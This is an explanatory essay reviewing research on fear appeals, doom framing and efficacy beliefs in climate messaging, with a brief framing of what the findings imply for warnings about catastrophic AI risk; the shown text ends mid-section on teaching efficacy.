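# Fear Appeals and Doom Framing in Climate Messaging, and What They Imply for Warnings About AI

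## What counts as a fear appeal, and what is the dispute about?

A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into a recommended response by describing a harm. Health campaigners, politicians and advertisers routinely use them, and psychologists have spent more than sixty years testing whether they work. Climate campaigners use them too, but the harm they describe unfolds over decades and no single listener can prevent it. Scientists, journalists and activists disagree over how frightening a climate message should be. Some say that most people underrate the danger and will act only once it alarms them. Others say that, past a certain point, talk of catastrophe persuades people that nothing can help, and they stop trying.

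People who warn that advanced AI could end humanity now face the same choice, because they too describe a disaster that has not yet happened and ask for measures that no listener can carry out alone. They have to decide how much of the worst case to describe and how much room to leave for hope. If they misjudge the balance, their audience may worry or pass the warning on but do nothing more.

### The terms

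In their meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples from earlier experiments. They counted a message as a fear appeal if its makers tried to arouse fear by stressing what would happen to people who ignored the recommendation. By this definition, a campaigner who describes the heatwaves of 2050 and asks readers to give up flying has written a fear appeal, but a journalist who describes the same heatwaves and recommends nothing has not. The dispute over climate messaging covers both kinds of writing.

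The definition depends on what a message contains, which may differ from what the reader feels. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear directly. So when Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that fear appeals work, they mean that frightening content works. Most of the experiments do not show whether fear itself caused the effect.

In this literature, threat means how severe the described harm is and how likely audience members think they are to suffer it. A reader in a cool northern city may agree that 45°C summers would kill people and still feel little threat, because she expects those summers to happen somewhere else.

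Efficacy is the belief that people can reduce the danger, and it comes in three forms. Self-efficacy is the belief that I can carry out the recommended action (I could go on holiday by train). Response efficacy is the belief that the action would work (fewer flights would slow the warming). Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can bring about the change by acting together (enough voters could make a government tax jet fuel). In most health campaigns the first two are enough, since a smoker who quits protects his own lungs. But a reader of a climate message can have self-efficacy without response efficacy, if she is quite sure that she could give up flying and equally sure that doing so would have no noticeable effect on the climate.

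A message can also lower readers' sense of efficacy. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) distinguishes messages that omit efficacy from messages that deny it. When a message omits it, readers rely on what they already believe about the remedy, but telling them the remedy will fail should lower their confidence in it and may make the message backfire.

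That distinction helps clarify the terms that cause the most trouble in the climate debate. A catastrophic message stresses severe, large-scale harm, whether or not it offers a way out. For example, the *Declaration of Rebellion* (2019), a manifesto of the British civil disobedience group Extinction Rebellion, calls the present "our darkest hour" and predicts catastrophe "if we do not act swiftly and robustly", which leaves a way out. A doom message is a catastrophic message so extreme that it leaves little or no room for hope. Mann, Hassol and Toles (2017), a climate scientist, a science communicator and a cartoonist writing in the *Washington Post*, cite Guy McPherson, an ecologist who insisted that climate change would probably drive humans and all other species extinct within ten years.

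Doomism is the belief that catastrophe is now inevitable and action is pointless. Ritchie's *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* describes doomists as thinking that 5°C or 6°C of warming is already "locked in" and that nothing remains except to prepare for the worst. Ritchie, a researcher at Oxford, puts likely warming by 2100 at 2.5°C to 3°C if governments keep their present policies. People can become doomists without hearing a doom message, and hearing one does not always lead to doomism.

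Researchers and commentators do not use "doom" consistently. Mann and colleagues apply "doomism" to both commentary and belief. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), an international team tested 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Members of that team later described one of the messages as "doom and gloom" in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*. A follow-up analysis, *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, calls the same message a "negative emotional induction". Neither label shows whether the message left any room for hope. Survey answers can be ambiguous too. In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, Ritchie reports a poll of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed", and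 adds that respondents may have meant different things by it. Some may have believed in extinction, and others may just have been very worried.

### The two positions

The dispute reached a wide public in July 2017, after the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a *New York* magazine cover story on the worst that climate change could do by the end of the century. According to a piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams (2017), more than two million people read the story. The piece also defended fear, citing Pacific Islanders who had turned the fear of losing their homes into the courage to confront powerful industries.

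In their op-ed, Mann and colleagues objected that Wallace-Wells's article overstated some climate risks, such as the near-term release of frozen methane. They wanted scientists to be frank about the risks, including the worst cases, but argued that overstatement makes the problem look like "an essentially lost cause, a hopeless fight". They thought doomist rhetoric does nearly as much damage as denial, because people who think the problem is a hoax and people who think it is out of control both see no reason to cut emissions. They also claimed flatly that "fear does not motivate", and named worry, interest and hope as the emotions that do.

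That last claim went further than the evidence at the time supported. Two years earlier, Tannenbaum and colleagues had found that fear appeals had a positive average effect and found no circumstances in which they backfired, though the literature they reviewed was largely about health. Mann has since put the point more carefully, saying in the Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024) that the science does not justify doomism and that "it potentially leads us down a path of inaction".

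Wallace-Wells (2019), in *Time to Panic*, responds to the charge of fatalism by arguing that "complacency remains a much bigger political problem than fatalism". He cites a survey in which 73% of Americans said that global warming was happening, and a poll in which a majority would not pay even $10 a month to address it. He treats it as obvious that they refuse because they don't think action is necessary yet, rather than because they think it is too late. He may be right, but neither figure shows why they refuse. He also credits Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which critics called alarmist in 1962, with bringing about the American ban on the pesticide DDT ten years later almost single-handedly. Even if the book did so, one success does not show how many other alarming books changed nothing.

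The best-known line on this side is "I want you to panic," which the Swedish school striker Greta Thunberg (2019) said in *Address at World Economic Forum*, followed by "I want you to act." Earlier in the speech she had said, "We can still fix this." Politicians objected that panic never leads to anything good. In her *Speech at the European Parliament* (2019), she agreed that panic is a terrible idea unless you have to, but argued that you have to when a house is burning. At Davos a year after the first speech, Thunberg (2020), in *Greta Thunberg's speech to Davos in full*, told those still worried about her use of the word that they could relax, because in her experience "it doesn't lead to anything".

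Ritchie objects most strongly to what adults tell children. She describes Rupert Read, a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, telling a school class that the question for them was what they would do "if you grow up". She calls this kind of message cruel, wrong and ineffective. An experiment on persuasion bears only on the last charge, because a false warning is still false if it moves people to protest. Her main scientific point is that there is no level of warming beyond which further effort is useless. Warming of 1.7°C will do less damage than warming of 1.9°C, and each further tenth of a degree adds to the damage.

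Thunberg, Wallace-Wells, Mann and Ritchie disagree less than their slogans suggest. All four say people can still limit the damage (Wallace-Wells thinks we have probably missed the two-degree target but can avert three degrees). They disagree about whether fear helps people act on that belief, and whether complacency or despair holds more people back.

Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, went further. *Heading for Extinction* (2023), an interview study by a Cardiff University researcher with ties to the group, traces the talk that Extinction Rebellion used to recruit members. In the first version, from 2018, Hallam told audiences that more than 2°C of warming was already locked in and compared the news to a cancer diagnosis. He expected most listeners to get upset and leave, but he was looking for the few who would stay. He thought 300 meetings would be enough to find about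 1,000 people in Britain willing to go to prison. By 2019 other members had rewritten the talk to be less shocking and to keep to the consensus reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. One of the members who edited it found those reports "sufficiently scary".

### The ladder of outcomes

People who disagree about whether fear works are often looking at different outcomes. It helps to sort findings by outcome, from lowest to highest: attention and sharing, belief, worry, policy support, intention, private behaviour and collective action. Collective action, or mobilization, means public action such as protesting, petitioning, joining a group or lobbying.

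Suppose researchers show 1,000 adults a short film of a city under water and another 1,000 a cooking film of the same length, then follow both groups for a year. These figures are invented.

| Rung | What the researchers record | Cooking film | Drowned city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and sharing | Shares a climate article | 20% | 32% |
| Belief | Agrees that people cause climate change | 70% | 70% |
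| Worry | Reports being very worried | 40% | 48% |
| Policy support | Backs a carbon tax | 45% | 45% |
| Intention | Plans to fly less | 30% | 33% |
| Private behaviour | Flies less over the year | 15% | 15% |
| Collective action | Joins a climate group | 2% | 2% |

The charity that paid for the film could truthfully report that it spread widely and left people more worried, but a minister counting support for the tax would see no change. The 63-country experiment had roughly similar results. According to the researchers' account in Scientific American, the "doom and gloom" message increased sharing but did not change climate beliefs or policy support, and it reduced the effort people put into a tree-planting task.

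People do not have to climb the rungs in order. Someone may join a march because a friend is going and start worrying about the climate afterwards. But effects tend to be smaller on the higher rungs, which researchers also measure less often. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one study had measured behaviour, and in that study fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

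### How to read the numbers

The people who watched the cooking film are the control group, and their results show what would have happened without the frightening film. Campaigners rarely have a control group. Extinction Rebellion Los Angeles' *Heading for Extinction and What To Do About It* credits the recruitment talk with moving people to act "in droves" and cites the 1,500 who turned out for the first protest in October 2018, but nobody can say how many of them would have come anyway.

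A control group is a fair comparison only if the two groups were alike at the start. Researchers therefore assign participants at random, with a computer in effect flipping a coin to decide which film each person sees. If people chose for themselves, those who were already anxious might pick the film of the drowned city, and their worry would look like an effect of the film. Random assignment spreads older people, worriers and sceptics across both groups. Any remaining difference between the groups at the start is due to luck, which matters less as the groups get larger. Researchers call a gap in results statistically significant when luck alone would seldom produce one that big, usually less than one time in twenty.

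A percentage-point change is the difference between two percentages. In the table, worry rises from 40% to 48%, which is 8 percentage points. This is also a 20% increase, because 8 is a fifth of 40. Press releases tend to use the larger number.

Many studies use scales instead of yes-or-no questions, and the scales differ. To compare them, researchers divide the gap between the groups' averages by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person sits from the average). The result is the standardised mean difference, or d:

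d = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If worry on a 100-point scale averages 56 with the film and 52 without, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means about 58% of the people who saw the film worry more than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29, which corresponds to about 61%.

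An effect size (d) can be misleading for two reasons. First, it depends on what the control group saw. Bigsby and Albarracín accepted experiments whose control group saw no message, a message without fear, or a weaker fear appeal, and in the last case d measures only the effect of the extra fear. Second, a pooled d may combine different outcomes. The 0.29 figure combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín pooled intentions with behaviour, and only 19 of their 158 comparisons included measures of both.

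An average can also hide a split audience, which makes Hallam's claim hard to test. He was willing to suppose that a message would drive away 99% of listeners if it made the other 1% ready to do something drastic. In an experiment with 500 people in each group, the group that received the message would contain about five such recruits. The message would appear to have failed on average, and five people would be too few for researchers to distinguish the effect from chance.

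## When does frightening people change what they do?

The average effect of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found covers both messages that worked well and messages that did nothing. Psychologists have been trying to explain the difference since the 1950s. Most now agree that fear works better on people who believe they can do something about the danger. They still disagree about people who don't believe this. Some expect a frightening message to have little effect on them, while others expect it to make them less likely to act.

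### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why fear appeals sometimes work and sometimes fail. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) describes the model as two judgements that people make in order.

Suppose a roofer reads a leaflet about skin cancer. He first judges the threat: how bad the disease is and how likely he is to get it. If he decides that it is rare or trivial, he ignores the rest of the leaflet. If he decides that he could well get it and die, he becomes frightened. Because he wants the fear to stop, he goes on to judge efficacy: whether a hat and sunscreen would prevent the cancer, and whether he could keep using them on a hot roof.

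If he answers yes to both, he thinks about the cancer and how to avoid it, and he usually does what the leaflet recommends. Witte calls this danger control. If he doubts the sunscreen or himself, he gives up on controlling the danger and tries to reduce his fear instead, which she calls fear control. He may deny the risk ("it won't happen to me"), avoid the subject because it frightens him, or dismiss the leaflet as manipulative, which is reactance.

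Someone who is frightened by a skin cancer leaflet and goes into denial can be hard to tell apart from someone who never thought it concerned them, since neither buys sunscreen. A more alarming leaflet might reach the indifferent person, but on Witte's theory it would push the frightened one further into denial. Witte and Allen therefore advise campaigners to measure denial and avoidance as well as attitudes and behaviour, so that they can tell why a campaign failed.

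The model adds severity and likelihood to get threat, adds self-efficacy and response efficacy to get efficacy, and multiplies the two totals. If efficacy is zero, the product is zero however great the threat. Multiplication alone can explain why a frightening message achieves nothing. To explain why one does harm, Witte needs a separate process, fear control, that works against the recommendation.

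### The older curve and its rivals

The idea that too much fear can make a message less persuasive is older than Witte's model. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts how, in 1953, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described people fending off messages that made them anxious by not paying attention, turning on the communicator, or later forgetting the message and playing down the danger. Such work led to the curvilinear model, an upside-down U in which moderate fear persuades best and strong fear persuades less because people turn away. The model considers only the amount of fear and doesn't account separately for efficacy.

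In 1970 Howard Leventhal distinguished between trying to control a danger and trying to control one's fear of it, but he could not explain what leads a person to do one or the other. Witte adopted his distinction and proposed that efficacy determines which one people do. Before her, Ronald Rogers had proposed protection motivation theory (1975, revised in 1983), which gives fear itself almost no role. In his theory, people judge how severe the harm is, how likely it is, whether the remedy works and whether they can carry it out, and they protect themselves when they judge all four to be high. Allen and Witte credit Rogers with explaining when a fear appeal works, but say his theory does not explain how one fails.

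Stephen Sutton's model (1982) is closer to ordinary economics. In it, people choose the action with the best expected result, so either making the harm look worse or making the remedy look better should help on its own.

These theories disagree most about how a frightening message affects people with little sense of efficacy. The table compares such a message with a milder one sent to the same people.

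| Theory | Strong threat, low efficacy |
|---|---|
| Curvilinear model | Less persuasive than a moderate message if the fear is strong, whatever the efficacy |
| Protection motivation theory | No gain, because people see no way to protect themselves |
| Extended parallel process model | More denial and avoidance, and possibly less action |
| Sutton's expected-utility model | Some gain, because threat helps on its own |

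A later theory contradicts Witte on defensiveness. *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk*, a meta-analysis by de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007), presents a stage model in which the defensive thinking that a threat sets off helps to persuade people.

### Four meta-analyses

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) is the English original of Allen and Witte's review. *Threatening communication* (2013), by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, is a much stricter review. The table lists both alongside the two meta-analyses from the previous section.

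| Meta-analysis | Studies it counted | Size | Outcomes | Average effect (d) | Threat with little efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | Mostly stronger against weaker fear appeals | Over 100 articles | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour, defensive reactions | About 0.22 to 0.30 for persuasion | Still beat a mild message, but with the most defensive reactions |
| Peters and colleagues | Experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination | 6 studies | Behaviour | 0.31 under high efficacy | No significant effect |
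| Tannenbaum and colleagues | A fear appeal against less fear or none | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | 0.29 | Weaker effect, no backfire |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The same, if the efficacy content was clear | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions, behaviour | 0.31 | Weaker effect without response efficacy, no significant backfire |

Allen and Witte report correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

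d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

They found that stronger fear appeals correlated with attitudes (r = 0.14, d ≈ 0.28), intentions (r = 0.11, d ≈ 0.22) and behaviour (r = 0.15, d ≈ 0.30), and more strongly with defensive reactions (r = 0.20, d ≈ 0.41). Stronger messages therefore produced more of the recommended behaviour and also more denial and avoidance, though people who reacted defensively were less likely to change.

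Allen and Witte sorted messages into four groups by high or low threat and high or low efficacy. Messages high in both were the most persuasive, as Witte's model predicts. But messages with high threat and low efficacy also did better than messages low in both, which Witte had not expected. They found no significant interaction, meaning that the effect of threat did not clearly depend on the level of efficacy. They suggest that they had too few studies to detect one, which may be right. Still, they tell practitioners that strong fear appeals work only alongside equally strong efficacy messages, which the persuasion results in their four groups do not show.

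Peters and colleagues thought that earlier reviews had included too many studies that could not show whether fear changes behaviour. On Sciencer (2016), a site for people who design behaviour-change campaigns, Peters explains that only experiments that both threaten people and raise their confidence in dealing with the threat (efficacy) can show this. His team therefore accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and found six. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

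Tannenbaum and colleagues screened 430 articles and kept 127, comparing the most frightening message in each study with the least frightening alternative. They found evidence that fear appeals without an efficacy statement work less well, but not that they backfire. Bigsby and Albarracín put the effect size in that dataset at 0.43 for fear appeals with an efficacy statement, compared with an average of 0.29 for all fear appeals. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than something they have to keep doing, such as exercising.

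Bigsby and Albarracín separated response efficacy (whether the remedy works) from self-efficacy (whether people can carry it out), which Tannenbaum's team had combined. Fear appeals that told people the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't address whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no difference (0.29 with the reassurance, 0.31 without). Bigsby and Albarracín advise message designers to always include response efficacy. Their finding on self-efficacy is less certain than it looks, because only one experiment in their collection varied it independently of response efficacy. They also suggest that the reassurances about people's own ability may have been too weak to change anyone's mind.

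The curvilinear model, which predicts that moderate fear persuades best, has found little support in any of this work. Allen and Witte found no evidence of a U-shaped or inverted-U-shaped relationship between fear and persuasion. Tannenbaum and colleagues pointed out that one experimenter's "moderate" message may be another's "mild" one, so they tested the model only on 21 samples from studies that used at least three levels of fear. In those samples, the strongest messages did no worse than the moderate ones.

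Defenders of the curve can reply that ethics rules stop experimenters from terrifying people, so the downturn may lie beyond the levels of fear they have tested. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* addresses this objection by comparing the fear that experimental messages produce with the fear that people report after wars and hurricanes. On a standardised measure, the messages scored 2.15 and the real events 2.01. This is some reassurance that the messages were frightening enough, although a rating may not mean the same thing after a short film as after a hurricane. Bigsby and Albarracín also cite newer work suggesting that a curve does appear when researchers track fear and persuasion within the same person instead of comparing people who saw different messages, but there are too few such studies for a meta-analysis.

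### A worked example

An effect size is easier to judge as a percentage of people. Suppose 40% of a control group do what a health campaign asks. If people's inclination to act follows a bell curve, and those above a cut-off act, then an effect size (d) of 0.31 moves the curve up by 0.31 standard deviations and raises the share who act to about 52%. Bigsby and Albarracín, like Tannenbaum's team, convert between d and percentages through odds, and their formula gives about 54%.

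We can convert the results of Peters and colleagues to percentages in the same way, if we treat their figures as though they came from one experiment. If 40% of people act when they believe in the remedy and have seen only a mild threat, a strong threat raises that to 52%. People who have seen the strong threat but have little belief in the remedy score 0.71 standard deviations lower than that second group, so about 26% of them act.

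| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild threat** | Somewhere from 26% to 40% | 40% |
| **Strong threat** | 26% | 52% |

The published effects don't determine how many people act when the threat is mild and efficacy is low (the top-left cell). The figure would be 40% if efficacy made no difference under a mild threat, but 26% if threat made no difference under low efficacy. Both can't be true, so at least one of the two must have an effect that six studies were too few to confirm.

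Whether fear backfires when efficacy is low depends on how many people acted in the group with low threat and low efficacy. If 26% did, frightening people without giving them efficacy had no effect. If 40% did, the frightening message stopped 14 people in every 100 from acting. In the six studies, the effect of threat under low efficacy was negative and just short of statistical significance. That leans towards backfire, but a seventh study could easily change the result.

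### Why the reviews disagree about backfire

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement. But a car-crash poster that never mentions seat belts doesn't change viewers' confidence in seat belts. In experiments on familiar health advice, many people who got no efficacy statement probably already believed that the advice worked and that they could follow it, so one would not expect the message to backfire on them.

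Messages that deny efficacy are a harder test of fear appeals, and Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed them separately. Fear appeals that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive effect of 0.23 in 17 comparisons. Those that said the remedy would be difficult had an effect of 0.09 in 10 comparisons, too small to tell from zero. Neither group shows a backfire, but with so few comparisons the estimates are rough. Once Bigsby and Albarracín adjusted for topic and other efficacy content, the effect of saying the remedy is difficult could have been anywhere from a reduction of 0.83 to an increase of 0.63. Better evidence may be slow to come, since many researchers think it unethical to deliberately lower people's confidence in a health measure.

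The positive averages may also overstate how well discouraging messages work. Bigsby and Albarracín suspect that experimenters, perhaps unintentionally, write their fear appeals more persuasively than the messages they compare them with. A well-written warning could then outperform a dull control text even if it tells people that the remedy is hard. To get around this, they compared fear appeals only with one another, using 19 comparisons in which the same experiment had varied both fear and efficacy. Among people who saw the frightening version, those who also got positive efficacy information scored 0.79 higher on intentions and behaviour. That is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues had found for behaviour alone. Efficacy matters a great deal once people are frightened. But neither comparison shows how the frightened people who didn't get positive efficacy information would have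 behaved if they hadn't been frightened.

"Backfire" can mean that a message makes people defensive or that it leaves fewer of them acting than in the control group, so a researcher who counts denial and one who counts vaccinations could report opposite results from the same experiment. Allen and Witte found that messages with high threat and low efficacy produced the most defensiveness, but still persuaded more people than messages with low threat and low efficacy.

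The outcomes differ too, since only Peters and colleagues counted behaviour alone. This matters less than it might seem, because Tannenbaum's team got consistent results when they analysed attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately, and Allen and Witte's correlation was slightly higher for behaviour than for intentions. But many of the experiments measured behaviour by asking people afterwards what they had done, for example whether they had sought help as a direct result of the message. People who have just been through a study on the dangers of something may well say yes even if they hadn't.

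Frightening people is easier than changing what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled experiments on road-safety messages and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing the message and feeling afraid, which converts to a d of about 1.7. In Bigsby and Albarracín's collection, the six comparisons on driving had an average effect of 0.13 on intentions and behaviour. These are different sets of experiments, but the gap is very large.

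Publication bias could inflate all these averages, because journals accept striking results more readily than null ones, so reviews may miss the null ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked researchers for unpublished data, and 9% of the articles they included were unpublished. Bigsby and Albarracín checked whether small studies with weak results seemed to be missing and found no gap. One of their tests did detect signs of bias, but correcting for it changed their estimate by no more than 0.01. Peters and colleagues had only six studies, too few for such a test to show much, and one unpublished null result would change their average far more than it would change the averages of the larger reviews.

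Newer research has covered more topics without settling the dispute. Of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, 42 date from 2020 to 2024, but only one measured behaviour. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis, found practically no difference in reactance between messages about what people stand to lose and messages about what they stand to gain (r = −0.02, 12 comparisons). Fear appeals are messages about loss, so this result counts against the idea that they provoke resistance simply by being negative. But most messages about loss are milder than fear appeals, and the analysis also found that people were less persuaded by messages that angered them.

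A Covid experiment, *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, used the crossed design that Peters and colleagues asked for. About 370 people read articles that varied in how much threat and efficacy they conveyed. The more threatening article did not strengthen intentions to follow Covid rules (an average of 58.0, against 58.1 for the milder one). We can learn little about fear from this, though, because the more threatening article raised perceived threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The efficacy text raised self-efficacy slightly and response efficacy not at all.

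Researchers who oppose fear appeals and those who defend them disagree less than their papers suggest. In a 2018 journal exchange, both sides agreed that fear appeals have at best small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something also raises their efficacy. They still disagreed about whether the effect can be negative.

### How much of this applies to climate

About 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis were about health, and effects varied widely by topic. Cancer messages had an average effect of 0.55, while messages about the environment or society averaged 0.06, from 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. In the worked example, a cancer message would raise the share of people who act from 40% to about 62%, and an environmental message would raise it to about 42%. The topic may not be the reason for the difference. After adjusting for what the messages said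 about efficacy, Bigsby and Albarracín could not distinguish environmental messages from messages about dental hygiene, which also did poorly. Eleven comparisons are also few, and the category covers more than climate change. But anyone who quotes 0.29 or 0.31 in support of frightening climate messages is relying mostly on experiments about smoking, HIV, cancer and vaccines.

In most of the health experiments, the person who acts is also the person at risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues quote a breast cancer leaflet that says one woman in fourteen will develop the disease and adds, "You also run that risk!" Climate campaigners can rarely appeal so directly to the reader's own risk. Much of what they ask for, such as eating less meat or travelling by train, must also be done repeatedly, and fear appeals worked less well for repeated actions than for one-time ones.

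The experiments also tend to show people one message and question them soon afterwards, whereas people encounter climate warnings for years, from many sources, and compare each new one with the last. Many participants were young, with nearly half of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons using people aged 18 to 22. Most participants also had little choice about paying attention. Allen and Witte note that nobody knows whether ordinary television viewers watch a frightening advertisement to the end or change the channel at once. If the most frightened viewers are the quickest to change the channel, experiments that make people watch will miss the avoidance that Witte's model predicts.

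The largest difference is in response efficacy, the only kind of efficacy information that Bigsby and Albarracín found to strengthen a fear appeal. As the example of giving up flying showed, a climate campaigner can seldom truthfully say that one person's action will work. Readers have to be convinced instead that millions of people acting together will make a difference.

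## Does it matter whether people trust their own power or the group's?

A person in a rich country causes about 10 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year, and the whole world causes about 50 billion. If that person stopped emitting altogether, the world's total would fall by about one part in five billion.

Her sacrifice still does some good. If each tonne does $200 of damage worldwide, cutting 10 tonnes prevents $2,000 of damage, which may well be worth the trouble. But that damage would have been spread over eight billion people, and her own share would have been a tiny fraction of a cent, so unlike a smoker who quits, she gets almost none of the benefit herself.

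Witte's model fits a smoker, who can protect herself by quitting. But a climate reader who calculates her own effect will conclude that she can do almost nothing to protect herself, and the model predicts that frightening her further will only make her more defensive. Yet many people do cut their emissions or join protests, so something else must move them. They may care about the other eight billion people, or they may see their actions as part of a group's. If 100 million people each cut 10 tonnes of emissions, together they cut a billion tonnes, which is 2% of the global total.

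### Four beliefs about power

Suppose a campaign asks the same reader to march for a jet fuel tax. She might hold only some of these beliefs.

| Belief | What she would agree with |
|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | I could go to the march on Saturday |
| Response efficacy | Marching puts pressure on the government |
| Collective efficacy | Enough of us, acting together, could get the tax passed |
| Participative efficacy | The campaign is more likely to win if I join it |

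Response efficacy and collective efficacy are nearly the same for protest, because a march works only if many people turn up. Participative efficacy is the belief that one's own contribution matters to the group's success. People can lack it even when their self-efficacy, response efficacy and collective efficacy are strong. For example, someone can be sure that a march of 100,000 people would succeed, and also sure that it would succeed without them.

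Survey questions often blur people's belief in their own power with their belief in the group's. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* reports how participants in a long-running study of families in the Bristol area answered when asked whether "what you do, however small, will make a difference" to the long-term effects of climate change. Among respondents, 52% said yes, 27% were not sure and 21% said no. Some of those who said yes may have been thinking of their own emissions, and others of the effect if everybody did the same.

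### What moves people to protest

One protester, like one reader of a climate message, can rarely change the outcome alone. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 182 effects from studies of why people join in anyway. The three causes it examined were a sense of injustice, group efficacy (its name for collective efficacy) and social identity, meaning how strongly people identify with the group. The table gives each cause's correlation with collective action, which includes attitudes and intentions, and then with behaviour alone. The last column gives each cause's influence when the other two are held constant, from the 27 samples that measured all three.

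| Cause | Correlation with collective action | Correlation with behaviour | Influence with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Group efficacy | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

In the social identity model of collective action, identifying with a group leads people to act, both directly and by making them more likely to resent the group's treatment and to believe that the group can win. Identifying with a movement (0.43) predicted action better than identifying only with the disadvantaged group it represents (0.34).

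Most of these studies were surveys, so people may have gained confidence in their group by taking part in collective action. Van Zomeren and colleagues compared the surveys with studies that allow causal conclusions and found an average correlation for efficacy of 0.36 in both, which makes reverse causation less of a worry. But the correlations are lower for behaviour than for intentions, and some of the behaviour was self-reported.

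In this model, the emotion that drives action is anger on the group's behalf, not fear. Feelings of injustice predicted action better (0.49) than the judgement that something was unfair (0.34). If the model is right, a film of a drowned city that blames nobody and shows no group to join would do little to get people to take collective action, however much it frightened them.

Efficacy also predicted action better when people faced a sudden, specific grievance, such as a new tax or an unwanted plant nearby (0.39), than when they faced entrenched disadvantage, such as discrimination (0.25). The gap became less certain once the researchers allowed for differences in method. Climate campaigns can involve either kind of problem. Residents fighting a new coal plant have a specific target, while people who want to end the use of fossil fuels are trying to change how the whole economy works.

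*Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people, confirmed the three causes and added a fourth, moral conviction. All four also predicted action by better-off people on behalf of others. This matters for climate change because many protesters in rich countries will suffer less from it than the people they march for. Someone who marches because she thinks it would be wrong not to doesn't need to believe that cutting her own 10 tonnes of emissions will protect her.

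### Private habits and public action

Climate surveys link personal efficacy to both private behaviour and support for policy. According to *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change*, people who feel more able to act make more effort to save energy at home. *Efficacy, Action and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks* (2018) found that people supported climate policy more if they thought collective and government action would work, and also if they felt personally capable. Both links held after the researchers controlled for ideology and beliefs about what causes climate change.

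That result fits awkwardly with the *Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)*, in which protest depends on group efficacy and not personal efficacy. The two can be reconciled, since protesting takes more time and effort than backing a policy in a survey. But confidence in the group may not be enough to get people to act. *Collective climate action* surveyed 652 students, 71 participants in a local climate project and 88 visitors to a climate event. The people most inclined to join community projects were those who identified with the group, felt able to take part, and thought their own contribution would count, a belief known as participative efficacy.

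People who doubt their own power to act may also be right. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* points out that someone who wants to use public transport may live where there is hardly any. Telling her that she can do it won't change that, but a government could by adding service.

Some campaigners hope that small private habits will lead people to public action, while others fear that the habits will replace it. Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) describes a study that followed nearly 2,800 people for four years and found neither effect. If that is right, a message that persuades people to recycle probably doesn't make them more likely to protest.

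### Why efficacy is hard to teach

Telling people that their actions count may not be enough to make them feel effective or act. *Ripple effects* (Hornsey, Chapman and Oelrichs, 2021) tested an explanation of four ways one person's behaviour can spread: by changing social norms, by putting pressure on companies, by putting pressure on politicians, and by snowballing as others copy it. In the first experiment (491 people), the explanation raised participants' belief that they could make a difference and their intentions to act, but not their donations to an environmental campaign. A second experiment (801 people) was redesigned to reduce the pressure to give the approved answer. This time the explanation had no significant effect on any outcome, so the earlier gains may have come from participants giving the answers they thought were wanted.

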